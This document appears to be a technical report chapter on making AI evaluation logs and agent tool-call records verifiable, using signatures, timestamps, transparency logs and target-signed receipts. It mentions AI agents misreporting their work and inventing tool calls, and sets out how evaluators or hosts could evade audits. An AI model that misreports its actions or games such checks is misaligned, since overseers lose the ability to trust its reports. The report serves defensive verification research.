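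A MAC works well when the same party makes and checks the tags. If only the harness has the key, the institute can detect changes to the stored log by anyone without the key. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses HMAC in this way to catch AI agents that misreport their own work. The agent's runtime, the program that carries out its tool calls, makes a tagged receipt for each call. The language model gets the receipt's identifier but never the key, so it can't invent a call and supply a valid receipt for it.

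Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. It flagged 91% of the errors and 4% of the clean scenarios, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls. These calls have no receipts, so a lookup should catch all of them, and Basu doesn't explain the misses. Basu also acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones.

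These tags protect the user from the model's mistakes, provided the user trusts the runtime. They would not settle the dispute over p3, because if the institute's harness tagged its log the same way, the institute would have the key and could tag any entry it liked.

### Ed25519 signatures

RFC 8032 defines the signature scheme Ed25519, which several recent receipt formats for AI systems use. Ed25519 works with points on a curve, where adding two points gives a third. B is a fixed public point, and [n]B means the sum of n copies of B. Computing [n]B is fast even for enormous n, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover n from [n]B on an ordinary computer. The multiples of B repeat after L steps, where L is a prime number slightly above 2²⁵².

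The private key is 32 random bytes. SHA-512, a relative of SHA-256 with a 64-byte output, expands them into two halves. The first half, with a few bits set to fixed values, is a secret number s. The second is a secret string called the prefix. The public key is the point A = [s]B. To sign a message M, the institute computes

```
r = SHA-512(prefix || M) mod L
R = [r]B
k = SHA-512(R || A || M) mod L
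S = (r + k*s) mod L
```

The signature consists of R and S, 64 bytes in all. A reader who has M, the signature and the public key checks that S is smaller than L, recomputes k, and checks the equation

```
[S]B = R + [k]A
```

A correctly generated signature passes verification because [S]B = [r + k·s]B = [r]B + [k][s]B, and the last two terms are R and [k]A. A forger who knew k in advance could choose any S and set R to [S]B − [k]A. But k is a hash of an input that contains R, so each new choice of R changes k.

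The number r must stay secret and differ from message to message. If the institute used the same r for two logs, anyone could subtract one S from the other to get (k₁ − k₂)·s, then divide by k₁ − k₂ to find s. Ed25519 avoids this by computing r from the message and the secret prefix.

A signature scheme is designed to be unforgeable. An attacker who has the public key and can obtain signatures on any messages it chooses still can't feasibly produce a valid signature on a message that the key's owner didn't sign. A rival with every log the institute has signed therefore can't feasibly forge the institute's signature on an altered log.

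Unforgeability protects an honest key owner against other people, but it doesn't stop a dishonest signer from choosing a public key that makes one signature valid for many messages. The curve has a zero point, which changes nothing when added to another point. If the institute published this point as its public key, [k]A would be zero for every message and the equation would reduce to [S]B = R. The same signature would then be valid for every possible log. Seven other points cause similar problems, so a verifier should reject all eight as public keys, but some software doesn't.

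RFC 8032 also lets verifiers check either the equation above or the same equation with both sides multiplied by 8. Honest signatures pass both checks, but a dishonest signer can make a signature that passes only the second, so two readers could disagree about whether the institute signed. Naming the exact check in advance prevents this.

### Whose key is it?

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these bytes. A rival could write a false log, generate a new key pair, sign the log and enclose the public key, labelled with the institute's name. The signature would be valid under the enclosed key.

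*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) defines signed receipts for decisions about whether to pass a request on to a model. Each receipt contains a public key, but the document warns against relying on that key alone. The verifier must compare it with a key obtained by another route. Checking the signature against only the enclosed key shows that the receipt has not changed since someone signed it, but not who signed it.

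Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, calls a signature checked against an attacker's key "strictly worse than no signature at all, because it provides false assurance". Farley added a rule against trusting enclosed keys after a public test of an earlier version exposed the gap. The reader may instead take the key from the issuer's website, if the reader can authenticate the site, or from a file set up beforehand. The institute could print its public key in a paper, as it could a digest, but one printed key serves for all its later logs.

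A signer can also pose as a second party. Farley's receipts can list the evidence behind a decision, with a signature from whoever supplied each item. An operator could create another key, claim it belongs to an independent auditor, and use it to sign the operator's own evidence. Farley therefore tells readers to count such a signature as independent only if they know from outside the receipt that someone other than the operator controls the key.

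### Is the key still good?

A thief who copies the institute's private key can sign false logs that pass every signature check. The institute should then revoke the key by announcing that readers should no longer rely on it. Farley recommends publishing each key's validity dates and regards every receipt signed with a stolen key as suspect. Chueayen does not define how keys are replaced or revoked, and notes that a theft also casts doubt on receipts from earlier years. Because the thief can backdate a false log, readers need a date supplied by someone else to distinguish it from genuine old logs.

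Both authors present offline checking of receipts as an advantage. But a reader who checks a receipt offline won't learn whether the issuer has recently revoked the key.

Revocation also lets a dishonest signer disown a signature. An institute that regrets its entry for p3 could claim that someone stole its key the day before the test. Keeping the key in a chip makes it harder to copy, but the chip will still sign whatever an authorised program sends it.

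### What did the signature cover?

The institute should sign the name of the test, the number of entries and the Merkle root together. If it signed each entry separately, anyone passing on the log could drop the entry for p3, and the other three signatures would still be valid. If it signed only an answer, someone could attach that answer and its signature to another prompt.

Farley's evidence signatures have a gap of this kind because they cover the evidence item, its status and sometimes its date, but not the decision the evidence supports. An operator can therefore copy an authority's genuine signature from one receipt into another, and Farley leaves readers to judge whether the evidence fits the decision.

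Basu's receipts include the number of results a tool returned, and Basu states that changing this number would invalidate the tag. But the paper's formula for the tag covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the digests of input and output, and the time. Under that formula, someone could change the count in a stored receipt from 3 to 5 without invalidating the tag. To detect the change, a checker would have to recount the results in the original output.

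The choice of algorithm can be a weak point too. Suppose a verifier accepts both HMAC and signatures and reads the choice from an unsigned field in the file. A forger can write "HMAC" there and compute a tag using the institute's public key as the HMAC key. The verifier looks up the same public key, computes the same tag, and accepts the forgery. Some libraries for JSON Web Tokens, often used for login credentials, have had this flaw. In Chueayen's format, a version number fixes the algorithm, and the signature covers that number. Farley's signature doesn't cover the algorithm's name, but Farley lists only signature schemes, and a receipt relabelled from one to another fails the check.

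### DSSE and in-toto

DSSE, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, is a format for signed files that builds the message's type into the signed bytes. The envelope contains a message, its type and one or more signatures. The signer doesn't sign the message alone but the string

```
DSSEv1 <length of type> <type> <length of message> <message>
```

The lengths count bytes and appear as ordinary decimal numbers. The type and the lengths serve the same purpose as the tags and length fields that go in front of data before hashing. For a message "draft I refuse" of type "answer" and a message "I refuse" of type "answer draft", the signed strings are

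```
DSSEv1 6 answer 14 draft I refuse
DSSEv1 12 answer draft 8 I refuse
```

A signature on a prompt is not valid for an answer, even if someone changes the type on the envelope.

DSSE also makes canonical JSON unnecessary, because the signature covers the exact bytes of the message. Farley's format needs canonical JSON, and an early version of the draft contained conflicting instructions on whether to hash the canonical text before signing. Two programs that followed different passages would have rejected each other's genuine receipts, so a failed check doesn't always mean forgery.

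The message inside a DSSE envelope is often an in-toto statement, a JSON document in a format that comes from work to secure software production. The statement contains the digests of one or more files, the type of claim being made about them, and the claim itself. For an evaluation, the file could be the log and the claim could describe the test.

Akka's *Signed evidence*, a page from a software company's manual, describes such a use. The company's tool for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses, wraps the record of each run in an in-toto statement and a DSSE envelope. The statement lists the dataset, the model, the build of the target, the kinds of attack, and the versions of the evaluators and scoring rules, and includes a digest of the final report. These details answer some of the questions that the institute and the developer left open about p3, such as which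 version was tested.

Akka's tool signs with the same key that the customer uses for software releases. All in-toto statements have the same DSSE type, so readers can tell a test report from a release record only by checking the type of claim inside the statement. Because the key is shared, the organisation that built the target also vouches for its test. Akka says compliance reviewers read the signed record as "proof the run happened", but the signature proves only that someone with the release key signed an account of a run.

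### Three receipt designs by key holder

Basu, Farley and Chueayen give the key to different parties.

| Design | Who has the key | What the label covers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | The agent's runtime | Tool name, digests of input and output, time | The runtime |
| Farley | A proxy that the agent's operator places between the agent and its tools | Tool name, whether policy allowed the call, time | Anyone with the public key |
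| Chueayen | The issuer, which decides whether a request may go to a model | Digest of the request, model name, decision, time | Anyone with the public key |

Basu's receipts come closest to recording what happened, because they include a digest of the tool's output. Farley's receipts record a decision, and Farley warns readers not to take an "allow" as evidence that the tool ran. A separate receipt, made afterwards, would have to record the result.

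Chueayen's receipt format has no field for the model's answer, so an "ALLOWED" receipt for p3 from the developer's gateway would fit both the institute's account, in which the model wrote a program, and the developer's, in which it refused. A "BLOCKED" receipt would mean that the gateway never sent p3 to the model, if the gateway recorded its decision truthfully. The model name is also only the issuer's claim, and Chueayen states that the receipt can't establish that the named model ran.

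Farley defines one receipt for evaluations, which records a contest between two AI agents on a comparison platform. Its required fields identify the contest, its category, both agents and the winner, but don't include prompts, answers or votes. A platform could sign a true result for every contest it publishes and leave out the contests that its preferred agent lost.

Farley's and Chueayen's documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which are working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Drafts expire after six months at most. The latest revision of Farley's draft, dated 29 August 2026, expires on 2 March 2027, and Chueayen's revision of 8 August expires on 9 February 2027. Both were therefore current in early October 2026, but neither is a standard, and the IETF's listing of Farley's draft shows no group that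 has adopted it. Farley lists eleven implementations and related projects, and all those that issue receipts come from Farley's own company.

### Replays and challenge nonces

In a replay, someone reuses a genuine signed message where it no longer applies. Suppose the institute tests model-A in March, gets a refusal on p3 and signs the log. In June it tests a new version, which writes the program. The developer could still send a customer the March log as the latest result, and the signature would be valid. Including the date and model version in the signed log would help, but only a customer who knew about the June test would see that the log was out of date.

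The customer can ask the institute directly, using a challenge nonce:

1. The customer sends the institute 32 random bytes and asks for its latest result on model-A.
2. The institute signs the nonce together with the name of the test and the current Merkle root.
3. The customer checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.

The developer can't reuse an earlier reply, even if it controls the connection, because that reply contains a different nonce. The institute couldn't have prepared the signature in advance, because it couldn't guess the nonce.

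The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the log may still be old, because a careless or dishonest institute could sign the March root with the June nonce. To show that an answer from model-A is new, the evaluator would have to send a nonce with the prompt, and the target would have to sign the answer and the nonce together.

Farley's receipts have a timestamp and no nonce, although an implementation may add one. When someone presents a receipt as permission for a current action, Farley recommends rejecting it if it is more than 24 hours old. An auditor reviewing past decisions should not apply this limit, because every old receipt would fail.

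### What a self-signed log is good for

The institute's signature on its own log is useful even to readers who doubt the institute, because without it the institute could deny having sent the root. If the institute signs the root it sends at 14:05, the developer can show the signed root to anyone, and the institute can't claim that the developer made it up, because that would have required the institute's private key. If the institute later signs a different log for the same test, the two signatures together prove that it changed its account.

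*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system that signs receipts for policy decisions about AI requests. Beshane acknowledges that a signer can keep two histories and show each to different people. Those people can discover the difference only by comparing what they received or relying on an outside witness.

Signing a record adds little delay to a model call that takes several seconds, even if the system also waits for storage to confirm that the record would survive a crash. In Beshane's tests on a recent Apple processor, the median time to write and sign a record was about 0.14 milliseconds without that confirmation and 16 milliseconds with it. Beshane's receipts show whether the confirmation arrived before the system signed, so a client knows whether the record behind the receipt might disappear in a power cut.

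But a signer can sign a false statement. Zhou made validly signed receipts that contradicted the audit records they referred to. The verification software accepted five of them because it didn't compare every field in the receipt with the audit record. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the software rejected all five. Such comparisons can find a contradiction between two records, but they can't detect a false answer that the institute writes in both.

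### The five histories

The table assumes that the harness labels the whole log just after the answer to p4 arrives. In the middle column, only the institute has the HMAC key and checks the tag. In the last column, a reader checks the institute's signature with the right public key.

| What lies behind the entry for p3 | HMAC tag checked by the institute | Signature checked by a reader |
|---|---|---|
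| 1. Someone edited the answer afterwards | Detected if the editor couldn't use the key | Detected if the editor couldn't use the key, or if the reader has an earlier signed version |
| 2. The prompt changed on its way to the model | Not detected | Not detected |
| 3. Another model answered | Not detected | Not detected |
| 4. The publisher left other runs out | Not detected | Detected only if an earlier signed log contains those runs |
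| 5. The call never took place | Detected only if someone who couldn't use the key added the row later | Detected only if someone who couldn't use the key added the row later, or if an earlier signed version lacks it |

For history 1, a tag or a signature gives better protection than a root that arrives with the log, because an outsider who edits the answer can't make a new tag or signature. An employee of the institute who can run the signing program can still edit the answer and sign it again.

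In histories 2 and 3, the institute may believe the entry and sign it in good faith. The developer could sign its own log, in which p3 ended in a refusal. An outsider would then have two valid signatures on contradictory entries and would know which party made which claim. If the parties had used a shared MAC key instead, the outsider couldn't even have told who made each claim.

In history 5, the institute's signature on an invented call can become evidence against the institute. If the developer can show from reliable records that no request arrived at 14:03:31, the institute can't blame the entry on whoever passed on the file. It would have to admit that the entry was false, or claim that its harness had failed or that someone had stolen its key.

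## Trusted timestamps and receipts from public logs

As Chueayen points out about AI receipts, a valid signature shows that the issuer signed the stated time, not that it signed at that time. A reader who doubts the institute's clock needs a date from someone else, either a timestamp authority, which signs digests together with the current time, or the operator of a public log, who adds entries to a list that others can inspect.

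### An RFC 3161 timestamp

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines a standard timestamp format, RFC 3161. Suppose the institute finishes its four prompts on 3 March, signs the log and wants a timestamp straight away.

1. The institute computes the SHA-256 digest of the signed file and sends it to the authority with the name of the hash function and a nonce.
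2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the digest has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the digest in any other way.
3. The authority signs a token that contains the digest, the time, a serial number, the nonce and an identifier for the policy it follows. It can also state how accurate the time is.
4. The institute checks the signature, the digest and the nonce, and makes sure that the authority's certificate is still valid.

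If the token gives the time as 14:05:00 with an accuracy of one second, a reader who trusts the authority knows that the signed log existed by 14:05:01. The log could be much older, because the authority will also stamp a year-old file.

The authority receives only a digest, so it never sees the prompts. It also leaves the requester's name out of the token, so a rival could obtain a valid timestamp on the institute's log. The institute should sign the log before having it timestamped, and submit the signed file so that the timestamp covers the signature.

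Two timestamps don't always show which file came first. If one log is stamped 14:05:00 and the developer's log is stamped 14:05:01, each with an accuracy of one second, their errors could add up to two seconds, so the developer's timestamp might be the older one. Adams and colleagues allow a reader to order two timestamps only if the gap between them exceeds the sum of their accuracies, or if both come from one authority that guarantees the order of its timestamps.

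A dishonest authority can sign a false time. The standard requires a trustworthy source of time but leaves clients to judge each authority by its published policies. The institute can reduce the risk by using two unrelated authorities, since both would have to lie for a false time to go undetected. The authority must also refuse hash functions with known collisions, because a single token would be valid for two logs with the same digest.

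### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps is a free system that uses Bitcoin instead of a timestamp authority. The institute's software mixes a random nonce into the log's digest and sends the result to a server. The server combines it with other people's digests in a Merkle tree and puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. The institute then gets a small proof file that lists the hashing steps from its digest to the header of a Bitcoin block.

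A reader can check the proof without trusting the server by repeating the proof's steps and comparing the result with the block header. To backdate a log, a forger would have to replace an old block and redo the computing work behind it and every later block.

A blockchain timestamp is less precise than one from a timestamping authority. The server may take hours to get its transaction into a block, and the time in a block header can be wrong by an hour or two. The timestamp is therefore too imprecise for timing a two-minute test, but it can show that a log existed before a dispute that began the following week.

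### No earlier than

An author can show that a file is no older than a certain time by including a value that nobody could have predicted before then. Randomness beacons publish such values at regular intervals, and NIST's prototype publishes 512 random bits every minute.

The institute could write the beacon's value for 14:02:00 into the first line of its log:

```
14:02:00   The beacon publishes the value V
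14:02:07   First entry in the log (p1)
14:04:15   Last entry in the log (p4)
14:05:00   The authority signs the digest of the file, which contains V
```

The file contains V, which the beacon published at 14:02:00, and the authority signed the file's digest at 14:05:01, so the institute must have finalised the file between those times. The reader has to trust that nobody leaked V early. Some beacons, such as drand, split the work of generating each value among several organisations so that a small group of them can't predict the next one.

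This bracket dates the file, but the events the file records may be older. The institute could have run the test in the morning, kept the answers, and added V and false times at 14:02. Putting V into each prompt would rule this out only if the target signed V together with its answer, as with a nonce.

### A public log

An institute could prepare five versions of its log, with different answers to p3, get a timestamp for each, and later publish whichever version suited it. The token would be valid, and nobody else would know about the other four versions, because an RFC 3161 authority has no duty to publish what it signs. If readers accept only logs that the institute has registered in a public log, all five versions have to appear there, and the public log's operator can't remove any of them unnoticed.

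Suppose the public log already has five entries when the institute submits its evaluation log. Registration then works as follows:

1. The institute sends the signed evaluation log, or a signed statement containing its digest.
2. The operator adds it as entry 6 and computes a new Merkle root over all six entries.
3. The operator signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the root and the time.
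4. The institute obtains an inclusion proof for entry 6.

In Certificate Transparency, the operator can first return a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period. Until the entry is in the tree, a reader can rely only on that promise.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the tree. To show that a later version still contains all the old entries in the same order, the operator supplies a consistency proof. Suppose the public log has grown from six entries to eight. Let A be the root of the subtree for entries 1 to 4, B the node for entries 5 and 6, and C the node for entries 7 and 8. The old root R6 and the new root R8 are

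```
R6 = H(0x01 || A || B)
R8 = H(0x01 || A || H(0x01 || B || C))
```

The consistency proof consists of A, B and C. A reader who has both tree heads computes the two right-hand sides and compares them with R6 and R8. If the operator had altered entry 3 after signing R6, the new tree would have a different A, so no single value of A would satisfy both equations unless the operator had found a collision in H. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

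### One log, two trees

A dishonest operator can keep two trees and show each to different people. Suppose both have the same first five entries. In the tree shown to the developer, entry 6 is an evaluation log with a refusal under p3. In the tree shown to customers, entry 6 is a log with a program under p3 instead. The developer and the customers all receive signed tree heads, valid inclusion proofs and, as the trees grow, valid consistency proofs. They can't discover the fraud unless they compare what they have received.

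If readers compare their tree heads and find two with the same number of entries but different roots, they can prove that the log's operator cheated, because the operator signed both. If the numbers differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which the operator can't produce if it showed them conflicting versions of the log. But a developer and its customers may never think of comparing tree heads. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the designers of Certificate Transparency called for its users to exchange tree heads but left the method to future work.

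A witness is an independent organisation that compares tree heads on behalf of readers. It keeps a record of the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs only if the new tree extends the old one. Readers reject tree heads with too few witness signatures. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol by Syta and colleagues.

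Requiring more witness signatures makes it harder for a log operator to show different readers conflicting trees. Suppose a reader accepts a tree head if at least k of n known witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting heads then need k signatures each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, an operator needs three dishonest witnesses to deceive two readers. With a threshold of two, it needs none, because it can show one tree to two of the witnesses and the other tree to another two.

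NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system for recording AI agents' work, combines RFC 3161 timestamps with a Merkle log whose tree heads witnesses co-sign. Seyedkazemi Ardebili still counts the timestamp authority, the log operator and the witnesses among the parties a reader has to trust. Witnesses need not read the log's entries, and they don't judge whether an evaluation took place.

### What a SCITT receipt certifies

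SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is the IETF's general design for public logs of signed statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe it in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943). Their examples come from the software industry, but a signed statement could equally be an evaluation log. They call the signer of a statement the issuer and the operator of a log a transparency service.

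When the institute submits its signed log, the service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which might admit only issuers from a list of recognised evaluators. The service then adds the statement to its own public log and issues a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The service must register its policy in that log too, so that auditors can see which rules applied and repeat the checks.

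The receipt certifies that the service registered this statement under its policy, not that the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". The institute and the developer could both get valid receipts for their contradictory logs. The service may not be able to read the logs, since issuers may encrypt their statements or submit only digests.

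A service's operator can choose a policy that admits every authenticated submission, so a reader needs to know what the policy required to interpret a receipt. A strict policy might reject an evaluation log that doesn't name the model version, but the service still couldn't verify that the named version produced the answers.

The receipt may not include a date. The service records when it registered each statement, but the example receipt in RFC 9943 contains only the size of the tree and the entry's position. A service can also issue a new receipt for an old entry, so a date on the receipt might be later than the registration. Readers can't assume that entries appear in the order issuers signed them unless the policy specifies that order.

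Birkholz and colleagues require that everyone with access to a log sees the same sequence of entries, but they let operators choose how to ensure this, for example by using witnesses. A receipt must contain an inclusion proof, but a consistency proof is optional, so a reader with a single receipt can't tell whether the operator keeps a second tree.

RFC 9943 appeared in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. In November 2026, the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed that a companion specification of the software interfaces was with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication. Another document, on one type of receipt, was awaiting a decision. The list also included 39 related documents, more than a dozen of them about AI systems or agents. One draft covers evaluation criteria set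 before a run. These related documents are proposals that the IETF has not approved as standards.

### A stolen key

Suppose the institute registers its log on the day of the test, with a program under p3. Three months later, someone who wants the record to show a refusal steals the institute's private key.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The institute signs its log and registers it |
| 10 June | The thief copies the private key |
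| 12 June | The thief signs a false log dated 3 March and registers it |
| 15 June | The institute discovers the theft and revokes the key |

Both evaluation logs have valid signatures and are dated 3 March. The public log's operator added the genuine one on 3 March and the false one on 12 June, so the public log's timestamps distinguish them. The thief can write any date in the file but can't change when the operator received it.

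The thief might avoid the public log and send the false log straight to a customer. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise readers to reject any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust.

Figuera makes this comparison a rule in Sello, a protocol in which the services that AI agents call sign receipts and publish them in a public log. A reader rejects a receipt if its key has been revoked and the public log recorded it at or after the time of revocation. Under this rule, the genuine log of 3 March remains valid, and readers reject anything the thief registers from 15 June onwards.

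However, the false log of 12 June passes, because the institute had not yet revoked the key. Figuera acknowledges this gap between theft and revocation. The institute could close it by backdating the revocation to 10 June, if it can work out when the theft occurred. It would then have to sign its genuine logs from 10 to 15 June with a new key and register them again. A reader who compares the dates might also ask why a log from March took three months to appear.

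Figuera presents using the log's time for revocation as apparently new among public logs and AI receipts. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2001, when Adams and colleagues explained that a timestamp can show that someone made a signature before the key's certificate was revoked.

The thief could try to bribe the operator. If the operator inserted the false log among the entries for March, the new tree would be inconsistent with the old tree heads, and honest witnesses would refuse to sign it. The operator could instead add the false log at the end and label it "3 March". Readers would then find it after entries from June, and if a witness dates its signatures, those dates would be further evidence that the log was added late.

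If someone steals the operator's key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the operator to return the log to its state before the theft and issue new receipts from there. A genuine entry made after the theft would have to be added to the log again, with a later date. An institute that also had an RFC 3161 timestamp for the entry could still prove the original date.

### One hour late

Now suppose the institute gets no timestamp at 14:05 and instead registers its log in a public log at 15:05, an hour after the test. The operator and the witnesses are honest, and readers know the institute's public key.

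| What lies behind the entry for p3 | If it happened before 15:05 | If it happened after 15:05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone edited the answer afterwards | Not detected if the editor could have the log signed | Detected |
| 2. The prompt changed on its way to the model | Not detected | Does not apply, since the test was over |
| 3. Another model answered | Not detected | Does not apply, since the test was over |
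| 4. The publisher left other runs out | Not detected | Detected if the registered log contains those runs |
| 5. The call never took place | Not detected if the row was in the log when the institute signed it | Detected if someone added the row later |

The last column is useful in the dispute over p3. If the developer first complained the next morning, the institute can't have changed the answer in response, because the log would no longer match what was registered.

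An hour is still long enough for every kind of fraud in the middle column. The log entries are about 42 seconds apart, so the institute could send p3 another 85 times before 15:05, even if it sent one prompt at a time. If each attempt again has a 5% chance of producing a program, the chance of getting at least one is about 99%. The institute could put that program in the log, give it the time 14:03:31 and register the result. It could also write all four rows at 15:04 without calling the model at all.

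The beacon value from 14:02:00 would not expose any of this. The institute could keep V in the first line and change everything below it, and the file would still fall within the bracket, which now runs from 14:02 to 15:05.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system, still under construction, that checks AI agents' actions against signed permissions. The system records its decisions in a hash chain and periodically has a digest of them timestamped under RFC 3161. Racioppi claims that an auditor can verify that this record is complete without trusting the operator, but also concedes that an operator can suppress records before the next timestamp. To address this, Racioppi suggests shorter intervals between timestamps and co-signing.

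The institute could shorten its own interval by registering the tip of its hash chain after each answer. An employee who wanted to change p3 would then have only seconds to do it. But a harness written to deceive could replace the answer before computing the digest. It could also send twenty copies of p3 at once and register only the answer the institute wanted.

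## Receipts signed by the system that received the prompt

A timestamp or a public log can reveal changes made to the institute's file more than a few seconds after each answer, but the institute still writes the file. To check the entry for p3, a reader needs a second record, made by the system that received the prompt.

### The route of p3

The harness puts p3 into a JSON request that also names the model and sets options such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. The request and the answer then pass through several stages:

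1. The harness encrypts the request and sends it over the internet.
2. The provider's gateway decrypts it, checks the customer's account and fills in missing options. If the institute buys access through a reseller, the reseller's gateway comes first.
3. Filters screen the prompt, and a router picks the machine that will answer.
4. A template joins the system prompt to the user's text, adds markers that show who wrote which part, and turns the result into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model reads.
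5. The model generates its answer one token at a time.
6. Software turns the tokens back into text. Output filters may remove or replace some of it, and the gateway sends the rest to the harness.

A digest covers only the bytes at the point where someone computes it.

| Point | Bytes | Who can compute the digest |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, before sending | The request as the institute wrote it | The institute |
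| Gateway, on arrival | The request as it arrived | The host or reseller |
| Model input | System prompt, markers and user's text, as tokens | The host |
| Model output | The answer before filtering | The host |
| Harness, on return | The answer as it arrived | The institute |

The institute's digest of p3 covers the words "Write a program that guesses a router's password". If the host used a system prompt to tell the model to treat every user as a security researcher, the model's input would be quite different, but the institute's digest would stay the same. Comparing it with a digest of the model input wouldn't reveal the instruction, because the template always adds text, so the two digests differ even at an honest host.

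Each party sees only part of the exchange. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) gives the example of a company's AI agent that renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees a valid request and its effect, but not the employee's instruction or the limits on the agent. The company has a log of both, but it also controls that log.

The institute can't assume that a message it sent arrived. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a verifier for messages between organisations' agents. The verifier supports a claim that a message was received only if the receiver signed a receipt, because neither a successful transmission nor a log entry shows that the receiver accepted the message.

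### A receipt, field by field

A target-side attestation is a statement about what reached the target and what it answered, made at the target rather than by the evaluator. For the institute's test, it could be a receipt that the host signs after each call:

```
nonce         32 random bytes chosen by the evaluator
request       digest of the request as the gateway received it
model_input   digest of the tokens the model read
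model         name, version and digest of the model's weights
answer        digest of the answer as the gateway sent it
counter       number of this call in the evaluator's test
signature     made with the host's private key over all of the above
```

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they distinguish it from other models with the same design.

The institute sends the nonce in a separate field so that it does not change the prompt. A correct nonce shows that the receipt is new, but the host could still have returned a stored answer instead of running the model again.

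**Request.** If the request digest equals the institute's own, nobody changed p3 between the harness and the gateway. A mismatch may be harmless, because gateways often add fields such as a tracking number. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts for existing model interfaces and lets the client choose which fields the digest covers. In one mode, the digest also covers the absence of certain fields. If the institute names the temperature field and leaves it out of the request, a reseller that inserts a temperature changes the digest.

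The **model input** field is the only one that can help detect a change to the prompt inside the host. The institute needs the system prompt and the template to recompute the digest. A developer that wants to keep these from the institute could show them to an auditor instead.

Guan's design can include a digest of the request after permitted changes. Each intermediary that makes such a change can sign a receipt containing digests of the request before and after it. Suppose a reseller changes the institute's request, a, into b, and the developer's gateway changes b into c. The two receipts link a to c, so a reader can see who made each declared change. Guan acknowledges that the host may also have added a hidden prompt without declaring it.

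The **model** field is only the host's claim, like the model name in an ordinary response. An honest host would name any substitute model that answered p3. If the host signs a false name and its routing records are ever disclosed, the receipt becomes evidence against it.

**Answer.** This field prevents the institute from replacing a refusal with a program, and the developer from replacing a program with a refusal, because the replacement's digest won't match. The institute should compare the digests as soon as the answer arrives. If the host sends a program but signs the digest of a refusal, the institute will notice, although it can't prove to anyone else which text it received.

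Many services send answers in pieces as the model writes them, and a broken connection can leave the harness with the first half of an answer. A refusal that opens with a general explanation might then look like compliance. Guan hashes the pieces into a chain that starts from the request. In simplified form, it is

```
c0 = H(request digest || digest of the changed request)
ci = H(c(i-1) || H(i || piece i))
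```

If the gateway made no declared changes, the request digest appears twice in c0. The host signs the last value, so a client can detect a missing, altered or reordered piece. If the host also signs intermediate values, a client that loses the connection can prove what it received up to the last signed value, and that the answer was incomplete.

Suppose the host numbers each receipt with a counter, and the institute sends p1 and p2 once, p3 twenty times and p4 once. The receipts are numbered from 1 to 23. If the institute publishes only four entries, readers can tell from the gap between the receipts for p2 and p4 that it left out nineteen calls. The institute could avoid the gap by making the extra attempts through another account, or by making them last and omitting their receipts. A hostile host could skip numbers to make an honest institute look selective, so the institute should check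 the numbers as they arrive.

| Field | History it bears on | What the field leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 5, a call that never took place | Whether the host reused a stored answer |
| Request | 2, a changed prompt | Changes after the gateway |
| Model input | 2, a changed prompt | Whether the host computed the digest from the real input |
| Model | 3, another model | Whether the host named the right model |
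| Answer | 1, an edited answer | What the model wrote before the output filters |
| Counter | 4, runs left out | Runs through other accounts or after the last published receipt |
| Signature | 1 and 5 | Whether the host's statements are true |

A host that dislikes its model's answer to p3 could send the answer without a receipt. In AEX, a client can require a receipt, and a service that can't supply one must then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. A dishonest host could still break this rule, leaving the institute with no proof of the answer.

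### Sello

AEX leaves the receipt with the client. In Sello, Figuera's protocol, the service that signs a receipt also publishes it, so that an AI agent's owner can find the receipt even if the agent or the company operating it would prefer to hide it. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which strangers' phones report the location of a lost tag in a form that only its owner can decrypt.

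When an agent calls a service, the service does the following:

1. It checks the agent's authorisation token, a signed credential that contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. It performs the action or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the digests of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt to the owner's key and signs the encrypted version.
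5. It submits the signed receipt to a public log.

The owner later searches the log for the token's digest, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts. The signed token has to contain the owner's key because an agent that could supply the key separately might substitute a different one, leaving the owner unable to read the receipts.

Figuera defines the design by four properties:

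- The service that receives the call signs the receipt, and neither the agent nor its operator has the signing key.
- Only the agent's owner can read the receipt.
- The receipt goes into a public Merkle log whose tree heads independent witnesses co-sign.
- The owner can find and check the receipts without relying on the operator.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and finds that none of the seven has all four properties. The comparison seems too harsh on one of them, Signet. Figuera gives it no credit for signing by the receiver, but also describes Signet tool servers that sign their responses with their own keys.

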